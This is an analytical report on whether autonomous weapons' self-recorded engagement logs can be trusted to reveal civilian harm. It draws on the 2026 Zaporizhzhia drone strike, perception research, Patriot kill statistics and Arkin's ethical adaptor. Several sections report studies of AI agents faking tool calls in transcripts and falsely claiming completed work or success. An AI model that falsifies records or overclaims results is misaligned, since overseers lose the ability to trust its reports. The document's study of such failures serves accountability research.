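# Reliability of Autonomous Weapons' Own Engagement Records for Assessing Civilian Harm

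## What does an autonomous weapon record about its own strikes, and who uses the record?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its engagement record, or log, is the data from its sensors and computer that it stores or transmits about its own attacks. After a strike, an armed force can use the record to estimate what the weapon hit and whether civilians died, and engineers can use it to correct the software. Often no one watches the attack, so the record may be the attacking side's only account of it.

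The reliability of such a record matters in law as well as in practice. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) argues that using these weapons lawfully requires being able to trace their operation, performance and effects back to the people responsible. A record that leaves out failures makes that tracing harder and distorts any count of civilian harm based on it.

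### Which weapons count as autonomous

Governments have argued in Geneva for 12 years over how to define an autonomous weapon. They agreed on a text in early September 2026 but had not published it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In the meantime, most discussion relies on two older definitions. In a position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines them as weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines them as systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2012 version said "human operator" and that the new one drops "human". The change probably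 makes little difference, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

In the Red Cross (ICRC) account, people launch or activate the weapon, and it then strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile". ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes this profile as a generalized approximation of a type of target. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike, according to the ICRC's standing position. This matters for record-keeping because, if the user does not know what the weapon struck, somebody has to find out afterwards.

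A drone that locks on to a target a person chose is a different and far more common case. The operator finds a vehicle on the video feed and designates it, and software steers the drone for the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and the Hindustan Times reports that both Russia and Ukraine now use it routinely. The Pentagon's directive classes such weapons as semi-autonomous because an operator still decides which individual target or specific group of targets to attack. They also leave better evidence, because a person looked at the target before the attack and the launch crew may have the video up to the moment the link failed.

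It can be hard to tell whether the operators or the weapon selected a target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relayed a New York Times investigation. Operators had launched it toward the station. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reported that onboard software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, then picked the final aim point. Under the Department of Defense definitions, a general class of object does not count as a target that an operator selected, though one could argue that the tanks at one particular petrol station do. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International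 Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Fully autonomous seems the better reading, since nobody appears to have picked out a tank. The instructions that the crew loaded before launch would help to settle the question, and an engagement record can include them.

### One engagement in order

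An engagement is one attack by the weapon on one target, from selection to impact or abort. A useful record begins earlier, at launch, because selection comes late in the flight and many errors start before it. Suppose an army sends a drone to look for military trucks. A designer could choose to have the drone keep the entries below, but very little public information shows which of them any fielded weapon keeps.

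1. At launch, the computer can store the time and position, the version of the software, the list of target types, and the limits that the crew set on the area and duration of the search. Most of these are human inputs. They show what people asked for, and they exist before anything has gone wrong.
2. During the search, cameras, radar or infrared sensors produce raw sensor data, meaning their unprocessed output before software interprets it. Alongside it the computer can log system status: battery level, the quality of the position fix, a camera fault, the loss of a radio link.
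3. At detection, the software marks a patch of the image as a possible object. It can write down the time, the outline of the patch and a score. A person whom the detector fails to mark produces no entry at all, although that person may be plainly visible in the raw image.
4. At classification, the software compares the object with its library of target types. The result is a derived entry, a line that states what the software concluded, such as "truck, confidence 0.91". That number is an output of the model. It does not mean that 91 out of 100 such objects are trucks unless somebody has checked it against known cases. A fuller log would also keep the runners-up ("bus, 0.06").
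5. At selection, a rule turns the classification into a target: the type is on the list, the score exceeds a threshold, the object lies inside the permitted area. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from another Washington think tank, describes the same logic in older American weapons, which would not start an attack on anything outside their library. The log can hold the rule, the threshold and the candidates that the software passed over.
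6. During the attack, the computer can store its steering commands, the position of the target in each frame, any jump of the track from one object to another, and the reason for an abort.
7. At impact, a one-way drone can have a last frame, a last position and perhaps a signal from the fuze. Then the data stop. An entry such as "target hit" would be a forecast made a fraction of a second before the explosion. A weapon that survives its own attack can keep a camera on the site and record the aftermath.

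The Zaporizhzhia drone shows why the last two steps need care. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone approached too low to clear an apartment building, hit the wall, and exploded near people sheltering there. If the drone had kept a log that ended at selection, it would probably have recorded a propane tank but not the wall or the people.

Raw data take up far more space than derived entries, which strongly influences what designers keep. One colour camera recording 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at three bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 187 megabytes of uncompressed data per second, or about 224 gigabytes in a 20-minute flight. Video compression can reduce that by a factor of a hundred or more, with some loss of detail. A derived entry might take 100 bytes. Ten entries a second would produce about a kilobyte of data per second, which a weak radio link can carry and a cheap memory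 chip can store for days.

A second analyst who has the raw images can re-examine them or run better software on them, and may find that a vehicle recorded as a truck was a bus. If the weapon saved only the line "truck, confidence 0.91", the analyst can check little more than whether the score exceeded the threshold.

Without status data, the other entries can be impossible to interpret. The Hindustan Times reports that the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet under development for the US Air Force, has switched between two companies' autonomy software in mid-flight. Anyone investigating a strike by such an aircraft would first need to know which program was flying it at the time.

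### Where the record ends up

Onboard storage can hold the most data because nothing has to be sent by radio, but whether anyone can read it depends on what happens to the vehicle. When a reusable aircraft returns, ground crews can copy its records. Records are even easier to recover from air defence systems. According to CNAS, the American Patriot and Aegis systems, in service since the 1980s, have modes in which they select and engage incoming aircraft or missiles on their own while a crew supervises. The interceptor missile destroys itself, but the radar and the computers that picked the target stay with the crew on the ground or ship, as they do with an automated gun.

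A one-way drone carries the computer that selected the target into the strike along with the warhead, so any data left on board would be in the debris. The same problem is multiplied in weapons that release smaller ones. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 submunitions, each able to find and attack an armoured vehicle by itself. The Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous because a person picks the group of vehicles, but one release can still mean up to 40 separate engagements.

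Investigators can recover data from a weapon's debris. In Ukraine, they recovered small Nvidia computers from the Zaporizhzhia attack and from intact test drones, and they could examine the contents because the modules had no encryption. An army that expects its enemy to recover such data has good reason to encrypt its logs or keep few of them. The Department of Defense directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in American systems, so anyone who found a weapon that meets the requirement could presumably recover much less from it.

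A radio link can save the record by sending it out before impact destroys the vehicle, but armies often turn to autonomy because radio links fail. Along the front in Ukraine, both sides jam so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. A drone that flies without a link cannot be stopped this way, and it does not reveal its operator's location. Boulanin and colleagues also list operating where communications are denied among the uses that autonomy makes possible. The roughly half-dozen drones in the Zaporizhzhia group transmitted nothing. Cost can also count against a link. The American LOCAAS, a munition that could fly as far as 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers, or a larger area closer in, never entered service because officials worried about unintended attacks. A data link to an operator could have carried back a record of its strikes.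 According to CNAS, such a link could have eased the officials' worry but would have added cost and new weak points.

The launch station can also hold a record of the strike. For a supervised air defence system, that record can be nearly complete. For a drone without a link, the crew has only the mission file, the software version and the launch time. Any record of what happened after launch, if one exists, is on the drone itself.

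### Who uses it

Operators are the first to need the record, while the weapon is still working. The Department of Defense requires the interfaces of its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to give "transparent feedback on system status", so that a trained operator can follow what the system is doing. An operator with a communications link to the weapon may be able to stop an attack. The crew can later use the same data to help decide whether to send a second weapon.

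Engineers use the record to find errors and retrain the software. Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon under its senior review, officials must verify that its makers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found in use. Raw images of the mistakes are far more useful for this than a count of successes. Defenders also try to confuse image recognition. In Zaporizhzhia, they now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks, Tom's Hardware reports. An engineer whose drones sent back only derived entries, without the images, might see fewer detections and not know why.

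Battle damage assessment is the military's estimate of what a strike did to its target. Commanders use it to judge whether the target still functions and whether to attack again.

Civilian harm assessment is the process of determining whether a strike killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property. It has to cover everyone and everything near the point of impact, which may not be where the weapon aimed. A record built around the target serves damage assessors reasonably well but can be nearly useless for assessing civilian harm, because the software may never have had a category for a person standing beside a targeted truck.

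Military lawyers, police and inquiries look most closely at the human inputs: who set the search area, who approved the target list, and what the crew knew about the place. Journalists, human rights organisations and other outside groups have an interest in the whole record but rarely see any of it. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic have asked the Pentagon to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent. Those reviews take place before development and before fielding, so even full transparency would not give outside groups access to strike logs.

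### How little is public

The Zaporizhzhia case seems to be the most detailed public examination of an autonomous weapon after a lethal strike on civilians, but it did not produce an engagement record. Specialists read the terrain images that the drone used for navigation and the code that specified what it should attack, both of which were loaded before the flight. These files show what the drone's makers wanted it to find, but not what its camera captured on 6 July. This may be why the Hindustan Times writes that the software "most likely" chose the propane tanks.

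Ukraine has published no more about its own engagements. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, said that the country had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. In September 2026 the defence ministry said successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year. That figure mostly covers weapons whose targets people choose, and it doesn't show how often strikes failed. An outsider would need the logs of the strikes that missed to work out the failure rate.

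The United States has published more of its rules than its data. The Department of Defense directive calls for data sources that relevant personnel can audit, and it tells the Pentagon's testing office to set standards for collecting data once a weapon is in the field, but neither clause lists what a weapon must log. The current manual on how US forces choose targets is not public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, says that outsiders can read only the 2018 edition. In the same report, a Pentagon official states that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Patriot and Aegis do have autonomous modes, but they date from the 1980s, and the official was presumably talking about newer software. If the statement is right, there may be few American logs of AI-selected strikes to release.

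Evidence about how reliable such records are therefore has to come mostly from related cases. Strikes by crewed and remotely piloted aircraft show how a force's own video and reports compare with what people later find on the ground, but in those strikes a person was watching the target. Older automated air defences selected targets themselves, but those targets were aircraft and missiles in open sky rather than vehicles in a street. Self-driving cars use the most similar perception software and keep detailed logs, although a car usually survives its crash and the police can examine it at the scene.

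## How can a weapon's own record leave out its failures?

In an invented example, an army launches a one-way munition to search farmland for military vehicles. Its software can apply three labels: "truck", "tank" and "launcher". The camera picks up a farm truck with a person standing beside it, and the munition dives. Just before the explosion, the computer transmits one line: "truck 0.91, impact, success".

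That line is correct by the software's definitions, because the object was a truck and the munition reached it. But the strike destroyed a farmer's property and killed a person, and an officer who read the line would learn neither fact. Each of these gaps is an omission, meaning a failure that is either missing from the record or recorded as a success.

| What happened | What the record contains | Why |
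|---|---|---|
| The truck belonged to a farm | "truck 0.91" | One label covers military and civilian trucks |
| A person stood beside it | Nothing | The software has no label for people |
| Two seconds earlier, the truck's score was only 0.62 | Nothing | The computer writes down only scores above 0.80 |
| The explosion killed the person | "success" | The camera died in the blast, and "success" means only that the munition reached its aim point |

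Readers are bad at noticing omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and language models spot flaws in chains of reasoning, and both had the most trouble with missing steps. A contradiction or an invented fact at least appears in the text. Readers of engagement records probably miss omissions too, since the line about the truck looks complete.

With so few weapon logs public, the best evidence on the software comes from cars and robots.

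### Gaps that open before impact

If the detector misses a person, the record has no entry for them. Even an object that is already being tracked can be lost quickly, as research on driving software shows. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a program that tracks a stopped car from frame to frame but loses it after nine missed detections in a row, which takes 0.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. In the scenario the paper analyses, five more missed detections lead to a crash.

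Such failures can leave no sign within the system itself. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a test in which a pedestrian detector failed without warning in 31 of 100 difficult driving scenarios. A separate monitor caught 29 of the 31 failures. In one case, it detected that a nearby pedestrian had vanished from the detector's output without leaving the area. That check works only if the detector has found the pedestrian at least once, so it would miss a person the detector never marked.

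A missing detection also matters in law, because the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Tsvetelina van Benthem, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, discusses the theatre in Mariupol that Russia bombed in 2022, where people had written "children" in Russian outside the entrances. If an autonomous weapon had made the attack, she writes, investigators would need to know whether its sensors detected the sign. If the log had no entry for the sign, lawyers could not tell whether smoke hid it or the software could not read it. The attacker might even offer the missing entry as evidence that no sign was visible.

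A different gap opens when the detector does mark an object but has no suitable label for it. Many classifiers turn raw scores into shares that add up to 1. If z is the raw score for each class, the share for "truck" is

p(truck) = e^z(truck) / [e^z(truck) + e^z(tank) + e^z(launcher)]

Suppose the farm truck gets raw scores of 3.0 for "truck", 0.5 for "launcher" and −1.0 for "tank". The share for "truck" is then 20.1 / 22.1, or 0.91. If engineers had added a fourth class, "farm vehicle", and the same image had scored 4.0 on it, the share for "truck" would have been 0.26 and the share for "farm vehicle" 0.71. The 0.91 in the record meant that the object looked much more like a truck than like a tank or a launcher, since the software had no civilian class to compare it with.

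Some detectors score each class separately, so a person might score low on all three labels and leave no entry. A confident wrong label can be harder to catch than a missing entry because it leaves no gap in the log. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* missed two failures, and both were pedestrians whom the detector had labelled with high confidence as something else, such as a statue.

Thresholds also remove information from the record. A detector can mark hundreds of weak candidates in each frame, most of them false, so designers have good reason to log only those above a certain score. But the record then omits the moments when the detector was less confident about a real object. In the invented engagement, a reader sees 0.91 and cannot tell that the score was 0.62 two seconds before. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a similar swing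 in a test drive at 10 miles an hour, with a confidence threshold of 0.75, in which confidence started high and then reversed when a person partly blocked the view.

A system may calculate that its confidence is low and still not report it. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examined lane-keeping software in production cars, including Toyota, Hyundai and Honda models. In about half of the periods when the software's confidence was low, the display still showed the status as "detected". The drivers seem to have compensated by watching the road, because their steering matched what the road ahead required rather than the displayed status. Nobody can compensate in this way for a munition flying without a data link.

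People can also be outside the picture. A camera covers a width of ground equal to 2d × tan(θ/2), where d is the distance and θ is the angle of the lens. A 40-degree lens covers about 218 metres from a distance of 300 metres, but only about 15 metres from 20 metres away. If the warhead's fragments can injure people 30 metres from the explosion, most of the danger area lies outside the last frames. Earlier frames, if the recorder kept them, may show who was standing there. The camera will not show people inside a building or under a roof.

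### Gaps that open at impact and afterwards

A one-way munition always stops recording before any harm occurs, however good its software. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, suggests that digital logs could help investigators by documenting the moments before an attack. That seems right, but civilian harm assessment is about what happens afterwards. Someone may die under a collapsed wall an hour later, or in a fire that spreads from a truck the weapon hit.

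The word "success" in a weapon's record is suspect. Designers have to define it by something the computer can measure, such as the distance to the aim point or a signal from the fuze. Some programs record success without measuring anything. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks on their own. Two of the four designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so the entry gave no information about the actual result.

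A weapon that survives its attack could inspect the result with its camera, and research on robot arms gives some idea of how well that might work. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) had 13 image-reading models judge whether 2,197 attempts at robot tasks had succeeded. It scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing earns 0.5. The best model scored 0.77, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks in which success depended on contact between parts. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". Smoke over an impact site makes the evidence similarly ambiguous.

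*Guardian* (2025), a detector trained specifically on robot failures, was also better at recognizing successes (91–92%) than failures (76–85%). Among faulty plans, it caught 63% of the steps that used the wrong object, the error in that test most similar to attacking the wrong truck. Robot arms work at close range in good light, so a detector would probably do worse with footage from a camera circling a burning vehicle.

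When some records are lost entirely, the ones that survive are not a random sample. Jamming that pushes a drone off course can also cut the link it uses to send its record. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and receives records from 70, seven of which show failures. The failure rate appears to be 10%, but if 15 of the other 30 drones also failed, the true rate is 22%. Crashes skew records stored onboard in the same way, because a reusable drone normally returns with its memory but may not if it hits a house.

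A drone with limited memory can lose its record of a strike even if it returns. Recorders often save new data over the oldest. Uncompressed colour video at about 187 megabytes a second fills a 64-gigabyte card in under six minutes. If a drone recording this way attacked and then flew home for half an hour, it would land with footage of only the return trip, unless an impact or a weapon release triggered the recorder to lock the file.

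Compression fits more video into the same memory by discarding fine detail, which can include distant people. At 500 metres, a 40-degree lens spreads about 364 metres of ground over 1,920 pixels, so a person half a metre wide covers fewer than three pixels across. Compression can easily blend those pixels into the field behind the person, and an analyst who later watched the video would see an empty field.

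Clock and position errors leave a strike in the log but attach it to the wrong place. If a drone flying at 30 metres a second has a clock that is one minute off, anyone who matches its log by time with a separate track of its flight will place the strike 1.8 kilometres from where it happened. Jamming can also force a drone to estimate its position from speed and heading. An error of 2% of the distance flown comes to 400 metres after 20 kilometres, which may be enough for the log to record a strike on a village as a strike on a field. When the villagers report a death, an officer who searches the log for strikes on the village will find none and may well reject a true report.

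Finally, people can edit or delete entries. Some will do so to hide a mistake, while others may have ordinary reasons, such as a headquarters that copies the one-line summary and wipes the video to free up space. Software with write access can also alter a record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face during a test. A tool call is the logged line that shows what an agent did, so the agents had falsified the part of the transcript that an investigator would trust most.

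### Reports that a language model writes

A weapon's computer could have a language model write a report on each attack instead of storing numbers in a passive recorder. The nearest evidence on how accurate such reports would be comes from AI agents that do programming and office work. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agents left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, against 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers chose demanding tasks, so other work may produce lower rates. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false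 or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. *AutoformBench* (2026) found more accurate reporting among agents that wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They correctly reported whether they had succeeded in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, although all ten errors were false claims of success. The agents could presumably run the checker before reporting, which may explain their accuracy. Advani's results fit that explanation. In simulated customer service, agents falsely claimed success in 45–48% of their failures where they alone controlled the system, but in only 3% where the simulated customer could check the result. A munition has no comparable way to check whether it killed a bystander, so the file reviews are probably the closer comparison.

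### Why errors of perception leave the fewest traces

All these gaps can affect any strike, but they do not affect all failures equally. Let H mean that a strike harmed civilians, and let S mean that the record shows it, in the sense that some entry would lead a careful reader to suspect harm. The record's miss rate, the share of harmful strikes that it fails to show as harmful, is then 1 − P(S | H). Harm has different causes, c, and the chance that the record shows it is an average over them:

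P(S | H) = Σ P(c | H) × P(S | H, c)

Suppose c is a misidentification, meaning the weapon attacked because its model missed a person in an image or mistook a farm truck for a military one. The computer writes its derived entries from the same model's output for the same image, so the error that caused the harm also determines what the record contains. If the computer processes the image only once, P(S | H, c) is zero for these errors.

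A second reading helps only as far as its mistakes are independent of those in the first. Let m be the chance that one reading misses a person, and ρ the correlation between misses in the two readings. Given that the first reading missed the person, the chance that the second one does too is

m + ρ(1 − m)

With m = 0.1 and independent readings (ρ = 0), the second reading misses the person 10% of the time, so the person appears in the record in 90% of cases. That share falls to 18% with ρ = 0.8 and to zero with ρ = 1.

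A weapon can easily record a guidance fault. If a steering fin jams, a sensor on the fin measures an angle that differs from the command, without relying on the camera or the image model. The log can then hold an entry such as "fin 3 stuck, impact 140 metres from aim point", which gives a reader good reason to check, though it does not prove that anyone died. An abort is also easy to record, because the computer itself makes the decision and can store the reason. Dead batteries, camera faults and lost position fixes are mostly easy to record too.

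Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, collected episodes that a simulated two-armed robot had logged as successes and tested how many of the false successes could be detected from its joint sensors. Nearly all could be detected when the robot had to pass a cube from one arm to the other. When it had to insert a peg, the joint sensors revealed only some, and adding a camera revealed most of the rest. A failure shows up in the data if it changes the readings of a sensor that had no part in causing it, as when a dropped cube changes how the gripper closes. A munition's measurements of itself do not reveal a bystander's death, because the death does not affect them.

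A log that captures some kinds of failure more often than others skews the picture of what goes wrong. Suppose that 20 of 100 harmful strikes result from guidance faults and 80 from misidentification, and that the log shows 90% of the guidance faults but only 5% of the misidentifications. Engineers would then find 18 guidance faults and 4 misidentifications. They would conclude that guidance causes about four-fifths of the harm when it causes one-fifth, and they would probably spend their money on improving guidance.

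How strongly errors correlate in a weapon's software is not public, but AI models do seem to be poor judges of their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had produced each answer. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was their own, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was. At those odds, a model that accepts half of the others' comparable errors would accept between 70% and 90% of its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that language models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from an outside source.

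Parts of a self-made record can still be useful. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten AI agents that checked their own work on computer tasks. When a check flagged an error, the error was real 92.65% of the time on average, but the checks missed many other errors. By analogy, an investigator should take a weapon's entry about its own failure seriously but infer very little from the absence of such an entry.

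The shared-cause argument applies in full only to derived entries, which record the model's conclusions. If the recorder also keeps raw images, a later examination doesn't have to rely on those conclusions and may find a bystander the model missed, though not one hidden from the camera by fog or a roof. A second kind of sensor, such as radar, would further weaken the link between the model's mistakes and gaps in the record. Later frames, taken as the weapon gets closer, may also contradict earlier ones. If the model's classification swings between "truck" and "launcher", a good log could preserve that warning. Some errors of perception may therefore be recorded, but a record that keeps only the model's conclusions is at its weakest on such errors.

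### Arkin's case for machine monitoring

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expects machines to observe and report misconduct more reliably than soldiers do. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General of troops deployed in Iraq. In the survey, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Only 43% of soldiers and 30% of marines agreed that they would report the needless destruction of private property. Arkin argues that robots working alongside troops could monitor the conduct of all parties "independently and objectively" and report violations, and that their presence alone might discourage some violations.

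He adds that people under stress tend to discard information that contradicts what they expect. He believes this contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot need not share that weakness, and it does not feel fear or anger.

Arkin has a good case when a robot films someone else. If a soldier beats a prisoner, the harm comes from the soldier's choice, and the soldier's motives don't affect the robot's camera, so the harm and the record have separate causes. The robot will sometimes fail to capture the beating, but not out of loyalty to the soldier. That would be a real improvement over a squad in which half the members might keep quiet.

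The case for robot monitoring is much weaker when the robot monitors its own attacks. Arkin uses "objectivity" to mean having no motive to distort, but a detector without motives can still miss the person beside the truck. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) state in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that their work assumes accurate target discrimination, which they describe as beyond the state of the art in most situations. When a weapon attacks the wrong target, that assumption has failed, and the monitoring relies on it too. Machines can also have a version of the *Vincennes* problem, since software with only three labels, all military, will tend to give one of them to a farm truck.

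The survey recorded what troops agreed they would do, not how often they actually kept quiet. An inquiry can also question silent soldiers years later, and some who would not volunteer a report may answer truthfully under oath. But if a detector never marked a bystander, there is no unreported detection for an inquiry to uncover.

### The ethical adaptor, and retraining on a flawed record

In *An ethical adaptor* (2009), Arkin and Patrick Ulam also proposed a way for a robot to respond to the harm it causes. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner summarised it in their 2016 paper. The adaptor is a program that keeps a running number called "guilt", which restricts the weapons the robot may use. The researchers stress that the robot does not feel anything.

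Before each attack, the robot estimates the collateral damage. Afterwards it estimates the actual damage, using its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. For each type of damage i, the guilt number rises if

d(i) − d̂(i) > t(i)

where d is the damage found, d̂ the damage predicted and t a tolerance. Criticism from human operators can raise it too. Each class of weapon has its own limit, lowest for the most destructive, and the adaptor switches off a class once guilt exceeds that limit. At a set maximum it switches off everything until a human overrides it or reviews the mission. During a mission the number can only go up.

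In one simulation, an uncrewed helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The designers gave each civilian death a weight of 1, deaths beyond the permitted level a weight of 50 and excess damage to buildings a weight of 25. They then scaled the total by 0.75 for a mission of medium importance:

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

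That is enough to switch off the bombs. The helicopter then attacks a second target with missiles and kills more civilians. This brings it to the maximum of 100, and it loses the use of all its weapons. The designers chose these numbers arbitrarily, to show that the mechanism works.

However, ground forces near the site discovered the two deaths, while the robot detected only the damaged building. Without the ground forces, the calculation would have been 0.75 × 25, or 18.75, less than a third of the original figure. Arkin and colleagues do not give the limit for bombs, so it is unclear whether 18.75 would have switched them off. If not, the helicopter could have bombed the second target as well.

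In the invented farm engagement, the adaptor would do nothing, because the software detects neither the person before the strike nor the body afterwards. It predicts zero deaths and finds zero deaths, so the difference is zero and guilt stays at zero. Arkin and colleagues write that the adaptor makes a robot progressively less destructive when outcomes are uncertain or inaccurate, but that holds only when a person or a system detects the inaccuracy. They included human reports from the start, and the simulation worked because of those reports. For a one-way munition, the adaptor would also need to sit somewhere else, perhaps in the launcher, because the munition has no second attack to restrict.

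Unrecorded harm does more lasting damage when engineers retrain the software on the weapon's records. The adaptor was designed to learn from reviews after each mission, but the researchers had not yet built that part. Bedi notes that robots which learn from recorded examples usually rely on their own checks to label which examples succeeded. If the farm truck enters the training data as a correct identification of a "truck", the next version of the software may be more likely to attack farm trucks.

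*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that such training has a limit. Suppose a model gets 20% of cases wrong and its checker misses 40% of those errors. Training can remove the errors the checker catches, which are 12% of all cases, but it gets no signal about the remaining 8%. The error rate therefore tends to stall near 8%, unless fixing the caught errors happens to fix some of the missed ones. This limit is higher when the model and the checker share the same weaknesses and lower when the checker is independent, though even an independent checker will catch fewer errors as the model improves and its remaining mistakes become subtler.

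Commanders depend on the same record. Van Benthem describes the law of war as a loop in which past attacks add to the knowledge that attackers must use when they plan new ones. If the record shows a hundred successes and no civilian deaths, a commander has some reason to send the munition over the next farm, and a court might find that decision reasonable given the information available.

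## What happened when machines' own records were checked against other evidence?

In March 1991 the US Army put the Patriot air defence system's success rate in the Gulf War at 96%. Eighteen months later, government auditors could find strong evidence of success in only about 9% of engagements. Part of the gap came from the way the Patriot's computer recorded kills.

Investigators made a similar comparison after the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and found that the ship's computer tapes were right and its crew was wrong. The Patriot and the *Vincennes* had crews, so they are only a partial guide to a weapon that finds and attacks vehicles on its own. A drone examined after the Zaporizhzhia strike in July 2026 is a much closer match, but it has left far less evidence. Although specialists could read its computer, no record of its attack has become public.

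### The Patriot's "probable kills"

A Patriot interceptor can work by exploding near its target. In 1991 its warhead held 45 kilograms of 50-gram pellets, and a small radar in the fuse set it off when a target came close, according to Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, a review that grew out of an American Physical Society panel. If the fuse detected no target in the expected time, the missile destroyed itself after a delay. The targets were Scuds, ballistic missiles that Iraq had lengthened to roughly double their range.

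The Patriot system's ground computer recorded when the interceptor's signal cut off. If that happened at the expected time, a symbol on the operator's panel marked a detonation. *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the House Committee on Government Operations' summary of a congressional investigation, describes the resulting entry as a "probable kill" indicator. The computer could not detect whether the warhead's pellets hit anything, so the entry showed only that the warhead had gone off near the point where the computer had calculated the target should be.

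The Patriot programme's chief engineer told auditors at the US General Accounting Office (GAO) that the fuse could detonate at up to six times the required distance from the target, with little or no chance of destroying it, and the system "would still record a kill". As a rough calculation, if interceptors had passed the Scuds at random points within the fuse's reach, only about 3% of the detonations would have been close enough, because a circle six times as wide has 36 times the area. Guidance presumably brought a larger share within the required distance, but the system would have recorded a kill either way.

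Patriot batteries sometimes fired when there was no Scud. On 18 January 1991, television viewers watched a Patriot fly into the clouds and explode, and announcers took it for the first hit of the war. Congressional investigators later found that no satellite had confirmed a launch that day and that nobody had found damage on the ground, according to Defense One (2023). The Army confirmed that radar interference from nearby jets had created a false target and that the Patriot had eventually destroyed itself.

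The lengthened Scuds tended to break up as they re-entered the atmosphere, and the Patriot system had trouble distinguishing the warhead from the debris. According to a trade newsletter cited in the notes to Lewis and Postol's *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), about 24 of the 158 Patriots launched were fired at empty sky and another 47 at debris. From 26 January, the batteries in Israel switched from automatic to semiautomatic mode so that they could engage only the fastest-falling object, the warhead.

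### How 96% became 9%

The official figure fell in steps as people looked at the evidence.

| Date | Source | Claim or finding |
|---|---|---|
| During the war | US officials | Patriots destroyed 100% of the Scuds they engaged |
| March 1991 | US Army | 96% success (45 of 47) |
| May 1991 | US Army | 69% success |
| April 1992 | US Army | 59% success, with 52% of warheads destroyed and high confidence in only 25% |
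| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a destroyed or disabled warhead in about 9% of engagements |

An engagement means all the Patriots that crews launched at one Scud. There were about 44 engagements, so the Army's 25% came to about 11 warheads. GAO examined those 11 and found strong evidence for about four, which gives the 9%. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) counted evidence as strong if it was, for example, a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing the Scud slowing sharply and debris appearing after the interception. The other seven had weaker support, such as radar data that put a Patriot close to a Scud, or a report that nobody had found damage.

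The 9% is the share of engagements for which there was good evidence of success, not the Patriot's success rate. GAO subtitled its report "Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed". The computer data could prove neither a kill nor a miss. The House Committee on Government Operations accepted that Patriots might have hit more than 9%, but the evidence for that was even weaker. An analyst at the Congressional Research Service, using the Army's own method, thought they might have destroyed one warhead.

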